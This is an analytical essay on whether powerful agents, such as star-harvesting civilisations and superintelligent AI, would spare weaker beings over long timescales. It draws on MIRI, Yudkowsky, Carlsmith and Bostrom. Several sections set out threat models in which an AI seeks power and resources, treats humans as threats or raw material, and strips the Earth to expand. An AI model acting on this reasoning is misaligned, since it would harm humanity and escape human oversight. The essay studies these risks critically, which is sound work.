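# Whether powerful agents can leave weaker beings alone over long timescales

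## What it means to leave a weaker being alone

Some agents are so much stronger than their neighbours that the neighbours survive only if the stronger agents let them. Political philosophy, the study of extraterrestrial civilisations and the debate about advanced artificial intelligence all raise the question of whether such an agent could leave weaker beings alone for thousands or millions of years. Some arguments conclude that it could not, because sooner or later it must control the weaker beings, remove them as a threat, ally with them or use them as a resource. Testing these arguments requires a clear idea of what leaving someone alone involves, and an extreme case is a good place to start.

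A civilisation that can use all the light of its star might share its system with a planet whose inhabitants have far less advanced technology. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev called civilisations with that much energy "Type II". The physicist Freeman Dyson had already described, in 1960, how one might look from a distance. As Wright (2020) explains in *Dyson Spheres*, Dyson meant a loose swarm of separate collectors on independent orbits, though popular culture has mostly turned his idea into a solid shell around a star. Astronomers often call the swarm a Dyson sphere too.

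To leave the Earth alone, the builders would first have to refrain from taking it apart. Dyson later argued that builders could in principle dismantle planets for material. Even the partial swarm sketched in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), which collects only 4 per cent of the Sun's power, would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. The builders would also have to let some sunlight through to the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the Earth's share of the sky as seen from the Sun at less than a billionth, so the builders would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for it.

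A gap for sunlight would not be enough to keep the planet habitable, though. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as waste heat unless it beams energy out of the system. Some of that heat would reach the planet. Peters found that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm enough to need artificial temperature control. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse*, a press account of his model, reports that a complete swarm near the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K, enough to vaporise the oceans. His partial swarm would warm it by less than 3 K. That swarm covers 22 per cent of a sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, as pv magazine reported.

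So the builders have two ways to spare the planet. They can forgo most of the star's light, or they can take it and run machinery that keeps the planet cool for as long as the swarm exists. In the second case, the inhabitants may notice nothing, but their lives depend on machinery the builders control. Once the swarm is complete, the builders can't leave the planet alone by doing nothing, because everyone on it would die without the cooling.

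### The terms

A powerful agent is an agent, or a group acting as one, that could override a weaker being's choices with little effort or loss. It need not be more intelligent than the weaker being. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses a popular analogy that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but notes that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. A more intelligent species may be unable to override a less intelligent one, and the dependence that matters here begins only when it can.

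A weaker being is one that has interests of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it, and that cannot stop the powerful agent from interfering. Leaving it alone means not destroying, using, directing or confining it, and not taking what it needs to live. The last condition covers cases like the swarm, whose builders could deprive a planet of light without ever visiting it. A similar idea in philosophy is "negative" liberty, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, the idea that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Peters's partial swarm is a borderline case for this definition of leaving a being alone. A warming of just under 3 K destroys nobody outright, but it is not negligible, and how much of it the inhabitants could cope with would depend on how they live.

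Four other attitudes or arrangements are easy to confuse with leaving alone. The inhabited planet can illustrate each of them.

*Indifference* means giving a being's interests no weight. Builders are indifferent to the inhabitants if they never consider them when choosing where to put their collectors.

*Protection* goes further than leaving alone. If the builders deflect an asteroid that would have hit the planet, they help the inhabitants in a way that leaving them alone did not require. Protection can also become direction, as when the builders go on to stop the inhabitants' wars and so decide how the inhabitants live.

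The inhabitants of a planet can easily mistake *confinement* for being left alone. If the builders touch nothing on the planet but turn back every spacecraft that tries to leave, the inhabitants might not discover for centuries that they are confined.

*Domination* means having an unchecked power to interfere with someone, whether or not one uses it. The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a well-meaning slave master who mostly lets his slaves get on with their lives but is free to whip them whenever he likes. Builders who do nothing to the planet, but whom nobody could stop if they changed their minds, are in the same position as the master. Leaving a being alone only requires not interfering with it, so the builders can leave the planet alone and still dominate it.

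### Why indifference offers no safety

A much more powerful agent's lack of interest in people may not stop it from harming them, though people often cite it as a reason to hope they would be left alone. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known illustration in a Reddit question session, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project need not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley that the project will flood, the ants drown.

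Hawking's ants are only an illustration, but chimpanzees are a real case. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the damage to everything else that humans want, such as land and wood. Having plenty of land already does not stop people from taking the chimpanzees' forest, because they can keep the land they have and take the forest too.

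The comparison is imperfect in one respect, because humanity does not act as one agent towards chimpanzees. No single body ever decided to clear their habitat or could have decided to spare it. A unified civilisation could make that decision, but it would still need a reason, and indifference is not one. Weaker beings can survive near an indifferent agent if they happen to live where its projects neither use nor disturb anything they need, like the ants in the next valley. A project that takes in the whole output of a star leaves few such places in that star's system.

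### Can it, would it, and for how long

The debate over whether the strong can leave the weak alone goes back at least to the Melian dialogue in Thucydides' *The Peloponnesian War*. It has since extended to superintelligence, meaning an artificial agent far more capable than any human. Bostrom (2012) tried to work out the likely motives of such an agent from general principles in *The Superintelligent Will*. The debate also bears on the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. Dyson arrived at the idea of his swarms by assuming that a species' energy supply keeps growing exponentially, and any neighbours would have to live beside that growth.

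In the dialogue, the Athenians combine several claims that need separate treatment. Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,400 soldiers to Melos, an island that Spartan colonists had settled and that had stayed out of the war until the Athenians plundered its land. The envoys refused to discuss justice, on the ground that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians asked whether Athens would accept them as neutrals, friendly to it and allied to neither side. The envoys refused, saying that Melian hostility could do Athens little harm but Melian friendship would look like weakness to the peoples Athens already ruled. Those peoples believed that any state still independent was strong and that Athens was afraid to attack it. The Melians replied that an attack on a neutral would turn every other neutral into an enemy. They refused to submit, and the Athenians besieged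 the city.

Athens could have left Melos alone in the sense that nothing prevented its fleet from sailing home. But the Athenian envoys claimed that gods and men "by a necessary law of their nature" rule wherever they can. If that law has no exceptions, Athens had no choice, and how sparing Melos would look to its subjects was irrelevant. If the subjects were the real reason, Athens might have left Melos alone had its empire been quieter. The envoys made both claims but argued only for the one about the subjects.

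Athens and Melos mostly debated whether Athens had *reason* to leave Melos alone, and entirely in terms of Athenian advantage, as the Athenian envoys had insisted. The Melians had a case on those terms, but it depended on how other neutral states would react, which neither side could know.

Melian neutrality might not have lasted. Melos had been neutral before, until Athens used force against it. In their final answer, the Melians proposed a new treaty that would suit both sides. If Athens had signed it, the island would still have depended on the Athenians continuing to think the treaty suited them.

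People often confuse these questions when they argue about much larger differences in power. They may show that a powerful agent would gain by taking a planet's resources, but it doesn't follow that the agent *cannot* refrain. They may also show that the agent would lose very little by refraining, but that doesn't mean the planet is safe for good.

### What makes an arrangement stable

Over long periods, the most important question is whether a powerful agent will continue to leave a weaker being alone. Such an arrangement is stable if small changes in the parties' power, beliefs or aims do not end it. A stable arrangement need not be permanent, since a large enough shock may still end it.

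Wright's review contains a good physical illustration of the difference. If someone built a rigid, perfectly spherical shell around a star, the star's gravity would exert no net force on the shell, whether or not the star sat at the centre. Nothing would pull the shell back into place after a small push, so it would drift until it hit the star, unless engines kept correcting its position. Physicists call this neutral stability. The shell behaves like a marble on a flat table rather than one at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back when nudged.

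Much of what passes for safe coexistence is like the marble on the table. Suppose the swarm's builders spare the inhabited planet only because they currently have no use for its share of the light. Nothing pushes them towards taking it, and nothing would bring them back if they started to. They might start if they grew more powerful and found new uses for the light, if they came to believe, wrongly, that the inhabitants were hiding a weapon, or if their descendants wanted different things.

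Changes of aim are the hardest of these to guard against, because an agent can bring them about itself without meaning to. Yudkowsky's MIRI essay gives an example. Even an agent that settles for a good enough result may find that the easiest way to get one is to build a successor that seeks the best result, much as a lazy person might create tireless servants if given the chance. The agent's modest aims give it no reason to object. Such aims are therefore not stable by themselves, but they may still hold if the agent also cares about what its successors do, a concern that would work like the engines on the shell.

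### Reasons, convergence and patience

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it serves a further aim. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people with very different plans all have reason to do it, because not filing brings trouble that would interfere with those plans.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final aims have reason to seek some of the same means. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present aims, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith gives a narrower version about advanced AI systems that plan in pursuit of aims their designers did not intend. He expects such systems to seek power by default because power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to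 play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith grants that the setting was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

Bostrom himself states some of the thesis's limits. An agent that can't easily gather resources may find more of them not worth having, and the presence of other powerful agents complicates the picture in ways he says nobody fully understands. Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom says that certain means raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, and Sharadin argues that the whole argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Even if the thesis is true, it gives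 an agent only a reason to want resources and safety. Whether that reason is strong enough to make the agent strip an inhabited planet depends on what the planet would add, what the agent would have to give up to take it, and whether anything in the agent's aims counts against taking it.

That comparison accounts for time through the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit one period later is worth now. A benefit of one unit that arrives *t* periods from now is worth δ*ᵗ* today. With yearly periods and δ = 0.9, a benefit a century away is worth less than a thirty-thousandth of the same benefit now, while with δ = 0.999 it keeps about nine tenths of its value. An agent is patient if its δ is close to 1.

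This difference can decide whether the builders spare the inhabited planet. Suppose that sparing it loses them one unit of value a year forever, starting now. The total loss is equivalent to losing 1/(1 − δ) units today, or 10 units if δ is 0.9 and 1,000 units if δ is 0.999. If getting rid of the planet would use up 200 units of value once, and nothing else counted, the impatient builders would spare it, while the patient ones would get rid of it. But if the intact planet instead gave the builders one unit a year, the patient ones would have a hundred times as much reason to keep it as the impatient ones.

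Impatience does not make an agent stop expanding either. Bostrom concludes that an agent that heavily discounts the future would still keep sending probes to gather more resources, because it would heavily discount both the resources needed to launch a probe a hundred million years from now and the resources that probe would gather.

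## The claim that every weaker being ends up controlled, threatening, allied or useful

The claim that a powerful agent must control weaker beings, remove them as threats, ally with them or use them is a reconstruction, because writers on the subject tend to defend its parts separately. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) comes close to it by giving three reasons to expect that a superintelligence whose aims had nothing to do with human welfare would wipe people out. The superintelligence could find other uses for the air, sunlight, water and food that people need. People could also compete with it for control, if only by building a second superintelligence with different aims. Even if it were too powerful to see anyone as a threat, its construction projects could heat and pollute the Earth until nothing could live there. MIRI doubts that trade would protect people, because one partner may gain more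 from overpowering the other than from trading.

The reasoning behind the list has three premises:

1. Given enough time, every being within a powerful agent's reach affects the agent's aims.
2. Every such effect is good or bad for those aims.
3. A rational agent acts on effects that are good or bad for its aims.

If all three are true, no weaker being stays ignored. A being that harms the agent's aims is then a threat, which the agent removes or controls. A being that serves those aims is a resource, or an ally if its willing help is worth more than anything the agent could take by force.

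### Whether every being within reach comes to matter

Whether the first premise holds depends on what counts as affecting an agent's aims. On a broad reading, taking up space is enough because, as MIRI points out, even the human body consists of matter that an agent could use for something else. The premise is then almost true by definition for any agent that can always use more matter, but the effect may be very small.

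On a more demanding reading, the weaker being must do something that affects the agent, such as launching spacecraft into a swarm of solar collectors that the agent has built around a star. Whether this eventually happens depends on how its probability changes over time. If the inhabitants of a planet have a 1 per cent chance of disturbing the swarm's builders in any given century, the chance that they never do so in 500 centuries is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. But if that chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, perhaps because the two civilisations are drifting apart, the chances add up to no more than 2 per cent however long one waits, so the inhabitants will probably never affect the builders.

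Isolation can make the premise false if it is complete from the start or increases quickly enough. The accelerating expansion of the universe, for example, carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Isolation within a single star system is much less secure, because it lasts only until the powerful agents find a use for the space around the weaker beings' planet.

A powerful agent can also come to care about more things without expanding into new territory. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that an AI in control of the world would at first let people decide matters that were less important to it and only later narrow their freedom. This is a conjecture, but it identifies a weakness in any safety that depends on being unimportant to a powerful agent, because the weaker being has no say in what the agent later finds important.

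### Effects that are mixed or very small

It can be hard to tell whether an effect is good or bad. Someone who knew nothing about pollination might want fewer bees because they sting, while a fruit grower wants more. An agent that removed a being as soon as it became a nuisance could lose a benefit it had not yet discovered.

Suppose a species is equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value per century for the agent. Its expected effect is zero, so the agent has no reason to do anything to it. But if the agent can find out which effect the species has, waiting to learn is better than removing it now, because the agent can then keep the species if it is useful and remove it if it is harmful. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent a reason to delay removing the species, but also a reason to study it, which can involve capturing its members or cutting them open.

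Other effects are very small, but an effect that is small compared with a powerful agent's wealth may still matter to that agent. Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in the swarm for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the builders' income by the same fraction that $77.18 is of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. He says Arnault would not hand over $77.18 if someone asked for it.

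Arnault presumably would not cross Paris to collect $77.18 either. Whether a loss is worth avoiding depends on how much effort it takes to avoid as well as on its size. An agent that ranked all outcomes exactly, and could think and act without using any time or energy, would take every effect into account, however small. Any real agent has to spend some time and energy noticing an effect, working out whether it is good or bad, and responding. It has good reason to ignore effects that matter less to it than that time and energy, even if each of them is, strictly speaking, good or bad.

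### When acting costs more than it gains

The swarm example shows how much depends on what the builders would lose by acting. Suppose discarded spacecraft from the inhabited planet drift into the swarm and break collectors. The expected loss is 1 unit of value a century, starting now, and getting rid of the inhabitants would mean a one-time loss of 3 units.

Builders who do not discount the future will get rid of the weaker beings, because the losses from leaving them alone equal the cost of removal after three centuries and grow with every century after that.

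Builders with a discount factor of 0.5 per century will leave the inhabitants where they are. They value the losses at 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or at most 2 units today, while preventing the losses would take 3 units. These builders would not seem short-sighted by human standards, because a factor of 0.5 per century means discounting by only about 0.7 per cent a year. The break-even point, where 1/(1 − δ) equals 3, is a factor of two thirds, which means discounting by about 0.4 per cent a year.

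Now suppose that the builders cannot remove the inhabitants but can police every launch from the planet. Policing takes 3 units a century and saves 1, a net loss of 2. More patience doesn't make it worthwhile, because the discount factor scales both amounts equally. In discounted totals, builders with a factor of 0.5 would use 6 units to save 2, and builders with a factor of 0.99 would use 300 to save 100.

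A long future therefore strengthens the case for acting when one effort ends the problem for good. After eradicating smallpox, humanity could stop routine vaccination against it, but it still has to control mosquitoes every year. A virus is hardly a being with interests, but the same comparison between one-time and recurring effort applies to weaker beings.

Assuming that removal always takes 3 units may make the inhabitants look safer than they are, because better technology tends to make removal easier. At 3 units, builders with a discount factor of 0.5 are too impatient to remove the inhabitants. But if they expect the figure to fall to 1 unit within a century, they will plan to do so. Tolerating the debris for one century and then removing the inhabitants is a burden of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 units in today's terms, compared with 2 for tolerating it forever.

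Other changes to the example help the inhabitants. If there is an even chance each century that the debris will stop for good, perhaps because the inhabitants learn to clean up after themselves, the expected loss is only 2 units, even for builders who do not discount at all. The builders may also be able to move their collectors out of the debris for a one-time loss of 1 unit, which would be better than both removing the inhabitants and tolerating the damage, at either level of patience. All these figures assume that the damage from the debris stays constant. A planet that might one day be able to destroy the swarm also raises the question of a preventive attack, made now because the target may be stronger later.

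Writers often assume, without showing it, that a powerful agent could easily remove weaker beings. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic analyses of AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the choice such a system faces becomes much more complicated. Even when overriding a weaker being takes little effort, the gain can be too small to justify it.

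The agent also has to know about an effect before it can act on it. People have always relied on gut bacteria to help with digestion, but nobody could deliberately act on that before the microscope. An agent that understood its surroundings far better than people do would miss fewer such effects, so this exception probably shrinks as the agent's abilities grow.

### Noticing a being without interfering with it

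Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the agent takes every weaker being into account, which it can do without interfering. For example, builders who move their collectors out of the debris are responding to the inhabitants' effect on them, but the inhabitants may never find out. An agent might even study a planet from a distance, conclude that any contact would do its own aims more harm than good, and stay away.

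The claim predicts something only if its labels have their ordinary meanings, and a being can then fit none of them. A defender of the fourfold list could reply that such builders still control the planet because they dominate it. But if "controlled" covers everyone whom a stronger agent *could* override, every weaker being is controlled by definition. The claim would then be true, but it would not help predict whether the builders will ever do anything to the planet. "Useful" has the same problem if it covers anything made of matter.

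### Two questions in one list

"Threat", "ally" and "resource" describe how a weaker being affects, or could affect, the powerful agent's aims, while "controlled" describes what the agent does to the being. Because the list mixes these two kinds of label, a being can easily fit two or more of them. After the Norman conquest of England, the English were useful to the Normans as workers, dangerous to them as possible rebels, and under their control.

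A weaker being can also fit one label because it fits another. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that an AI that wanted to use humans' resources would recognise that humans did not want this and so posed a threat to its goals. On this view, humans are threatening because they are useful. Thompson (2025) presents an economic model of a superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth. If it had no rivals, it would have a stake in whatever people went on producing, and Thompson expects it to behave like a "rational autocrat" rather than destroy them. People would then be controlled, and would survive because they were useful.

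Labels also change over time. MIRI gives the example of horses, which did much of humanity's work until cars replaced them. People slaughtered the surplus animals, and after that the survival of horses depended on how fond people were of them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why such changes are likely. A being can be useful for many things without being the best means to any of them, so it stays "useful" only until the agent finds something better. In chess, for instance, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone.

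The list omits some relationships. Parents direct a small child for the child's own sake, so the child is a ward, not an ally or a resource. A state may respect a tiny neighbour's borders because it believes the neighbour has a right to them. Some beings are not worth doing anything about, like the inhabitants whose debris is less trouble than removing them would be. The list also leaves out bystanders like Hawking's ants, which drown although nobody fears them, wants anything from them or is trying to control them.

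A classification can cover all of these cases if it separates the weaker being's effect on the stronger party's aims from the stronger party's response. The effect may be helpful, harmful, mixed or negligible. The stronger party may ignore the being, avoid it, bargain with it, protect it, use it, direct it or remove it.

| Weaker party | Effect on the stronger party's aims | Response |
|---|---|---|
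| Gut bacteria | Mostly helpful | People feed and house them without meaning to, and kill some with antibiotics |
| Laying hens | Helpful | Farmers confine them and breed them to lay faster |
| English elites after 1066 | Harmful, as rivals for power | The Normans took over their land and offices |
| English peasants after 1066 | Helpful as workers, harmful if they rebelled | The Normans ruled them and lived off their work |
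| Jellyfish | Slightly harmful to swimmers | Swimmers mostly keep away from them |
| Rainforest animals | Negligible to most people who clear forest | People destroy their habitat as a side effect |

Gut bacteria and hens are both useful to people, but people treat them very differently. People mostly leave gut bacteria alone, largely because they benefit without doing anything and, so far, most have had little to gain from managing the bacteria more closely. With hens, people get more eggs by interfering. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the same website, describes how factory farms came to keep chickens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Over the past thousand years, breeders also produced faster-laying hens, as well as meat chickens so heavy that some cannot walk.

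The Norman conquest of England shows that members of a conquered people can fall in different places on these axes. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the conquest as an analogy for superintelligence, recounting how a few thousand Norman and allied soldiers defeated the army of a much larger kingdom at Hastings in 1066. The Normans then reorganised landholding, law and church offices so that power ran through their own networks, and largely disempowered the native elites. But they still needed peasants to work the land. Rulers of many overseas colonies similarly feared some of the colonised, employed others and ignored those who lived far from anything the rulers wanted.

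A large difference in power also doesn't determine how the stronger side treats the weaker one. In the blog essay *Threatening Goldilocks*, Tait sorts ways of dealing with a rival by relative power and by how soon the threat will arrive. Tait sees little reason to spend effort on a much weaker rival, but notes that the stronger side can exploit such a rival as much as it likes. Whether it does depends on whether the rival has anything the stronger side wants, and whether the stronger side has a reason not to take it.

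### Two other ways of sorting relationships

An optimistic view of advanced AI uses a different classification, based on evolutionary biology and game theory. On this view, powerful agents with conflicting aims usually settle into one of three patterns. In *mutualism*, each side gains something from the other, as people and the bees they keep do. In *conflict avoidance*, each side loses less by keeping away than by fighting, as with swimmers and jellyfish. *Indifference*, on this view the most common pattern, is how people relate to most plankton. The optimistic conclusion is that an AI whose aims conflict with human ones would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, rather than kill or enslave them.

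This classification also mixes effects (mutualism), responses (avoidance) and attitudes (indifference). More importantly, none of the three patterns amounts to being left alone. Mutualism can mean domestication, and the optimistic view accepts that an AI might in some sense farm people, perhaps to their benefit. People and mosquitoes count as avoiding conflict because mosquitoes survive as a species, even though people kill enormous numbers of them. The optimists grant that indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species.

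The optimistic case is that most relationships between species do not end in catastrophe, and that greater ability makes it easier to avoid or cooperate with others as well as to kill them. On this reasoning, an AI's greater ability is no reason to expect catastrophe more often. But people have had few projects in the open ocean, which is partly why they have left most plankton and jellyfish alone. The pattern may therefore reflect the limits of human activity more than how powerful agents behave in general.

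The argument about resources is also weak. Let *r* be the resources needed to remove a being, *a* the resources needed to avoid it, and *b* the value of what its removal would free up, minus anything the being was worth alive. For an agent that cares about nothing else, removal is better whenever *b* is greater than *r* − *a*. If greater ability pushes both *r* and *a* towards zero, even a small positive *b* is enough. The optimistic view is right that ability alone does not decide the matter, because *b* may be negative. But as *r* and *a* fall, a weaker being's safety depends more and more on what it is worth alive compared with what its removal would free up.

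Another account of how humans and AI might evolve together seems to rule out separation. It describes five possible long-term arrangements, in which AI is an adversary, a slave, an isolated mind, a god or a partner. On this view, only partnership can last in a future where people still have a real say. The argument against isolation is that a strictly isolated AI is of little use, while the advice of a loosely isolated one still shapes what people and institutions do. Isolation also breaks down because organisations that let AI further into their work gain an advantage over those that hold back.

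However, people confine an isolated AI of this kind rather than leaving it alone, and they want its help. The pressure to end its isolation comes from its usefulness and from rivalry among its users. A powerful agent with no rivals would face neither pressure if it had no use for the weaker being near it. On this view, rule by a godlike AI might also be stable for a time in a mechanical sense, but it is unacceptable mainly because people would lose their influence and perhaps eventually their lives. So the claim that only partnership can last is partly a judgment about which futures are acceptable.

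The model for partnership is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer survive outside their host cells. The partnership has lasted for more than a billion years, but by ending the bacteria's independence. It is good evidence that very unequal partners can stay together, but little evidence about whether they could have stayed apart.

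### What the four labels are good for

The labels are still useful as a list of motives that could lead an agent to stop ignoring a weaker being. Anyone who expects the swarm's builders to leave a planet alone should be able to explain why its inhabitants will not become worth using, fearing or recruiting, and why the builders will not want to control them for some other reason.

Each explanation needs its own evidence. Plentiful material elsewhere makes the builders less likely to want the planet's, but it doesn't reduce their fear of weapons the inhabitants might build. Proof that the inhabitants are harmless removes that fear, but it may also make them easier to exploit. Waste heat could kill the inhabitants even if the builders had none of these motives, so a useful checklist would also have to cover how the builders' other projects will affect the planet.

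## The weaker being as a resource

A weaker being can become a resource without doing anything, because it lives on or consists of something a powerful agent can use. The argument that this puts it in danger is based on opportunity cost, the value someone gives up by not using a thing in another way. If the swarm's builders can use sunlight, any light they leave to an inhabited planet is unavailable for their own projects. Unless they have a reason to leave it, they will take it whenever it is worth more to them than the trouble of taking it, even if they don't dislike the inhabitants.

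The argument depends on instrumental convergence, at least for resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a mathematical result that partly supports this. If an agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones and loses nothing else in the change, the best result it can expect stays the same or improves. Real resources do not meet these conditions, because acquiring them takes time and can provoke a response. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds only some support for the idea that very different agents would seek money, energy and computing power. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), one formal account of why agents would avoid being shut down also suggests "without extended argument" that they would accumulate resources.

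The assumption is reasonable for the swarm's builders because energy has so many uses. It does not establish how much they would gain from the small amount of energy that the planet receives.

### The Earth's share of the Sun's light

Imagine a sphere around the Sun with a radius equal to the Earth's distance, *d*, which is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, whose area is 4π*d*². The Earth, with a radius *R* of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

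π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky gives 4.54, which is where his figure of $77.18 out of Arnault's $170 billion comes from. In absolute terms, the Earth's share is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, several thousand times as much power as humanity now uses.

The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that the gap in the swarm follows the Earth around its orbit. If the builders kept collectors out of the whole ring of sky that the Earth crosses in a year, they would lose *R*/*d* of the light, or about 4.3 parts in 100,000. The same share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million. Turning collectors edge-on as they passed in front of the Earth would bring the loss back down, but someone would have to keep doing this for as long as the swarm existed.

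Waste heat could make the builders give up much more. If they could not cool the planet and had to stop at the 4 per cent of the Sun's power that Peters calculated for his partial swarm, they would forgo the other 96 per cent, equivalent to $163 billion of Arnault's $170 billion. If cooling took few resources, they would give up far less than that, though still more than the planet's sunlight alone.

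### What the comparison with Arnault refutes

Yudkowsky is answering a claim he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. This assumes that an agent won't take sunlight it doesn't need. Arnault doesn't need another $77.18 either, but it doesn't follow that he will give it to a stranger, because being able to spare the money isn't a reason to give it away.

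Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault does not show that a powerful agent with some reason to spare weaker beings would take their light anyway. He acknowledges that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, and that an AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Whether the agent wants people alive matters far more than how much energy it has. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives.

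Several readers objected that Arnault is a poor example because he gives a lot to charity. One of them put the total at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in question. Yudkowsky answers that rich people give to causes they choose. If Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible recipients than that.

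Another reader replied that people would be asking an AI for only one Earth, not billions. A third imagined the AI asking why humans should get a planet when every earlier generation of machines could claim one too. These two replies differ on how many others have an equally good claim. Sparing one planet would take less than a billionth of the builders' light, but sparing a billion such planets would take 45 per cent. In a system with a single inhabited planet, the builders could grant every claim of this kind and lose almost no light, but they would still need a reason to do so.

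### Taking both

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that a powerful agent can have the resources of the Earth and the resources of everywhere else. People who expect abundance to protect the weak often picture the agent choosing between the two, and going to the asteroids because they are easier to mine than an inhabited planet. That is a reason to mine the asteroids first, but the planet's resources would still have value.

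In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI proposes a different test: whether a place holds more energy than it takes to extract. Applying this to living things, he estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight on that square metre for a day. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of the Earth's sunlight. A complete swarm would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second, so the fuel in living things would matter mostly to an agent that had not yet built its swarm and wanted to build it sooner.

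Soares's test also doesn't account for the limit on how much machinery an agent has at any one time. Machinery that is stripping a planet can't mine an asteroid, so the agent may do better to leave the planet until later, even if it would yield more energy than it takes to exploit. This protects the inhabitants only until the agent has used up the asteroids and other better deposits, when the same reasoning favors exploiting the planet next.

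### Where the agent starts and what delay costs

Which resources an agent takes first depends on where it starts. The Sun is 8 light-minutes from the Earth and, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, about 270,000 times as far. For an AI built on Earth, the nearest resources would be people's own, and it might strip the Earth to reach other star systems even if it wanted only a few of them. Agents from another planet would probably start with their own planet.

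The stronger party also loses something by taking, even when taking is easy. In a discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, one reader wrote that the United States could easily invade Costa Rica but would presumably lose more than it gained. Another replied that an AI with very advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing.

Sparing a planet may set back a fast-growing agent mainly by delaying its growth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a similar range, from one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. These figures are guesses, but a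 simple calculation shows how the fraction can be so small. If an agent could eventually reach ten billion galaxies, and the expansion of the universe carried one of them out of reach every three years, a month's delay would lose a thirty-sixth of a galaxy, or about 3 parts in a trillion of the total.

That calculation treats a galaxy reached late as no worse than one reached early. For an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.95 a year, postponing everything by a month loses 0.4 per cent of its value, over a million times the losses in the previous paragraph. Impatience could save a planet if removing it took a large effort now and brought only small benefits later. But if sparing the planet delays everything else, impatience gives the agent a reason not to spare it.

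Competition has a similar effect. Christiano thinks a society of AIs would lose almost nothing in the long run from a few days' delay. But if those AIs were fighting one another, the one that moved a few days faster could end up with a much larger share. Each might then strip the planet, even though together they could have spared it and lost almost nothing.

### Satiable and insatiable preferences

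The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent is unlikely ever to have enough that it stops finding new uses for other beings' resources. Some preferences are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them completely. The supplement's example is oxygen. Divers who run short of it will fight their way to the surface, but people with plenty of air do not stockpile canisters. A wish to improve the world is closer to insatiable, because there is nearly always something more to do.

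An agent with both satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall. If its total satisfaction is the sum of a hundred satisfactions and ninety-nine of them stop rising at some point, the sum still rises as long as the last one does. So an agent that could meet almost all its aims with the output of one nuclear power plant might still want all other resources for the remaining aim.

According to the supplement, uncertainty and the desire to defend something also have this effect. An agent might never be certain that it has reached its goal, and so keep using resources to become slightly more certain. Or it might want to protect something until the end of time, against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could go on checking the colour and building defences around the car.

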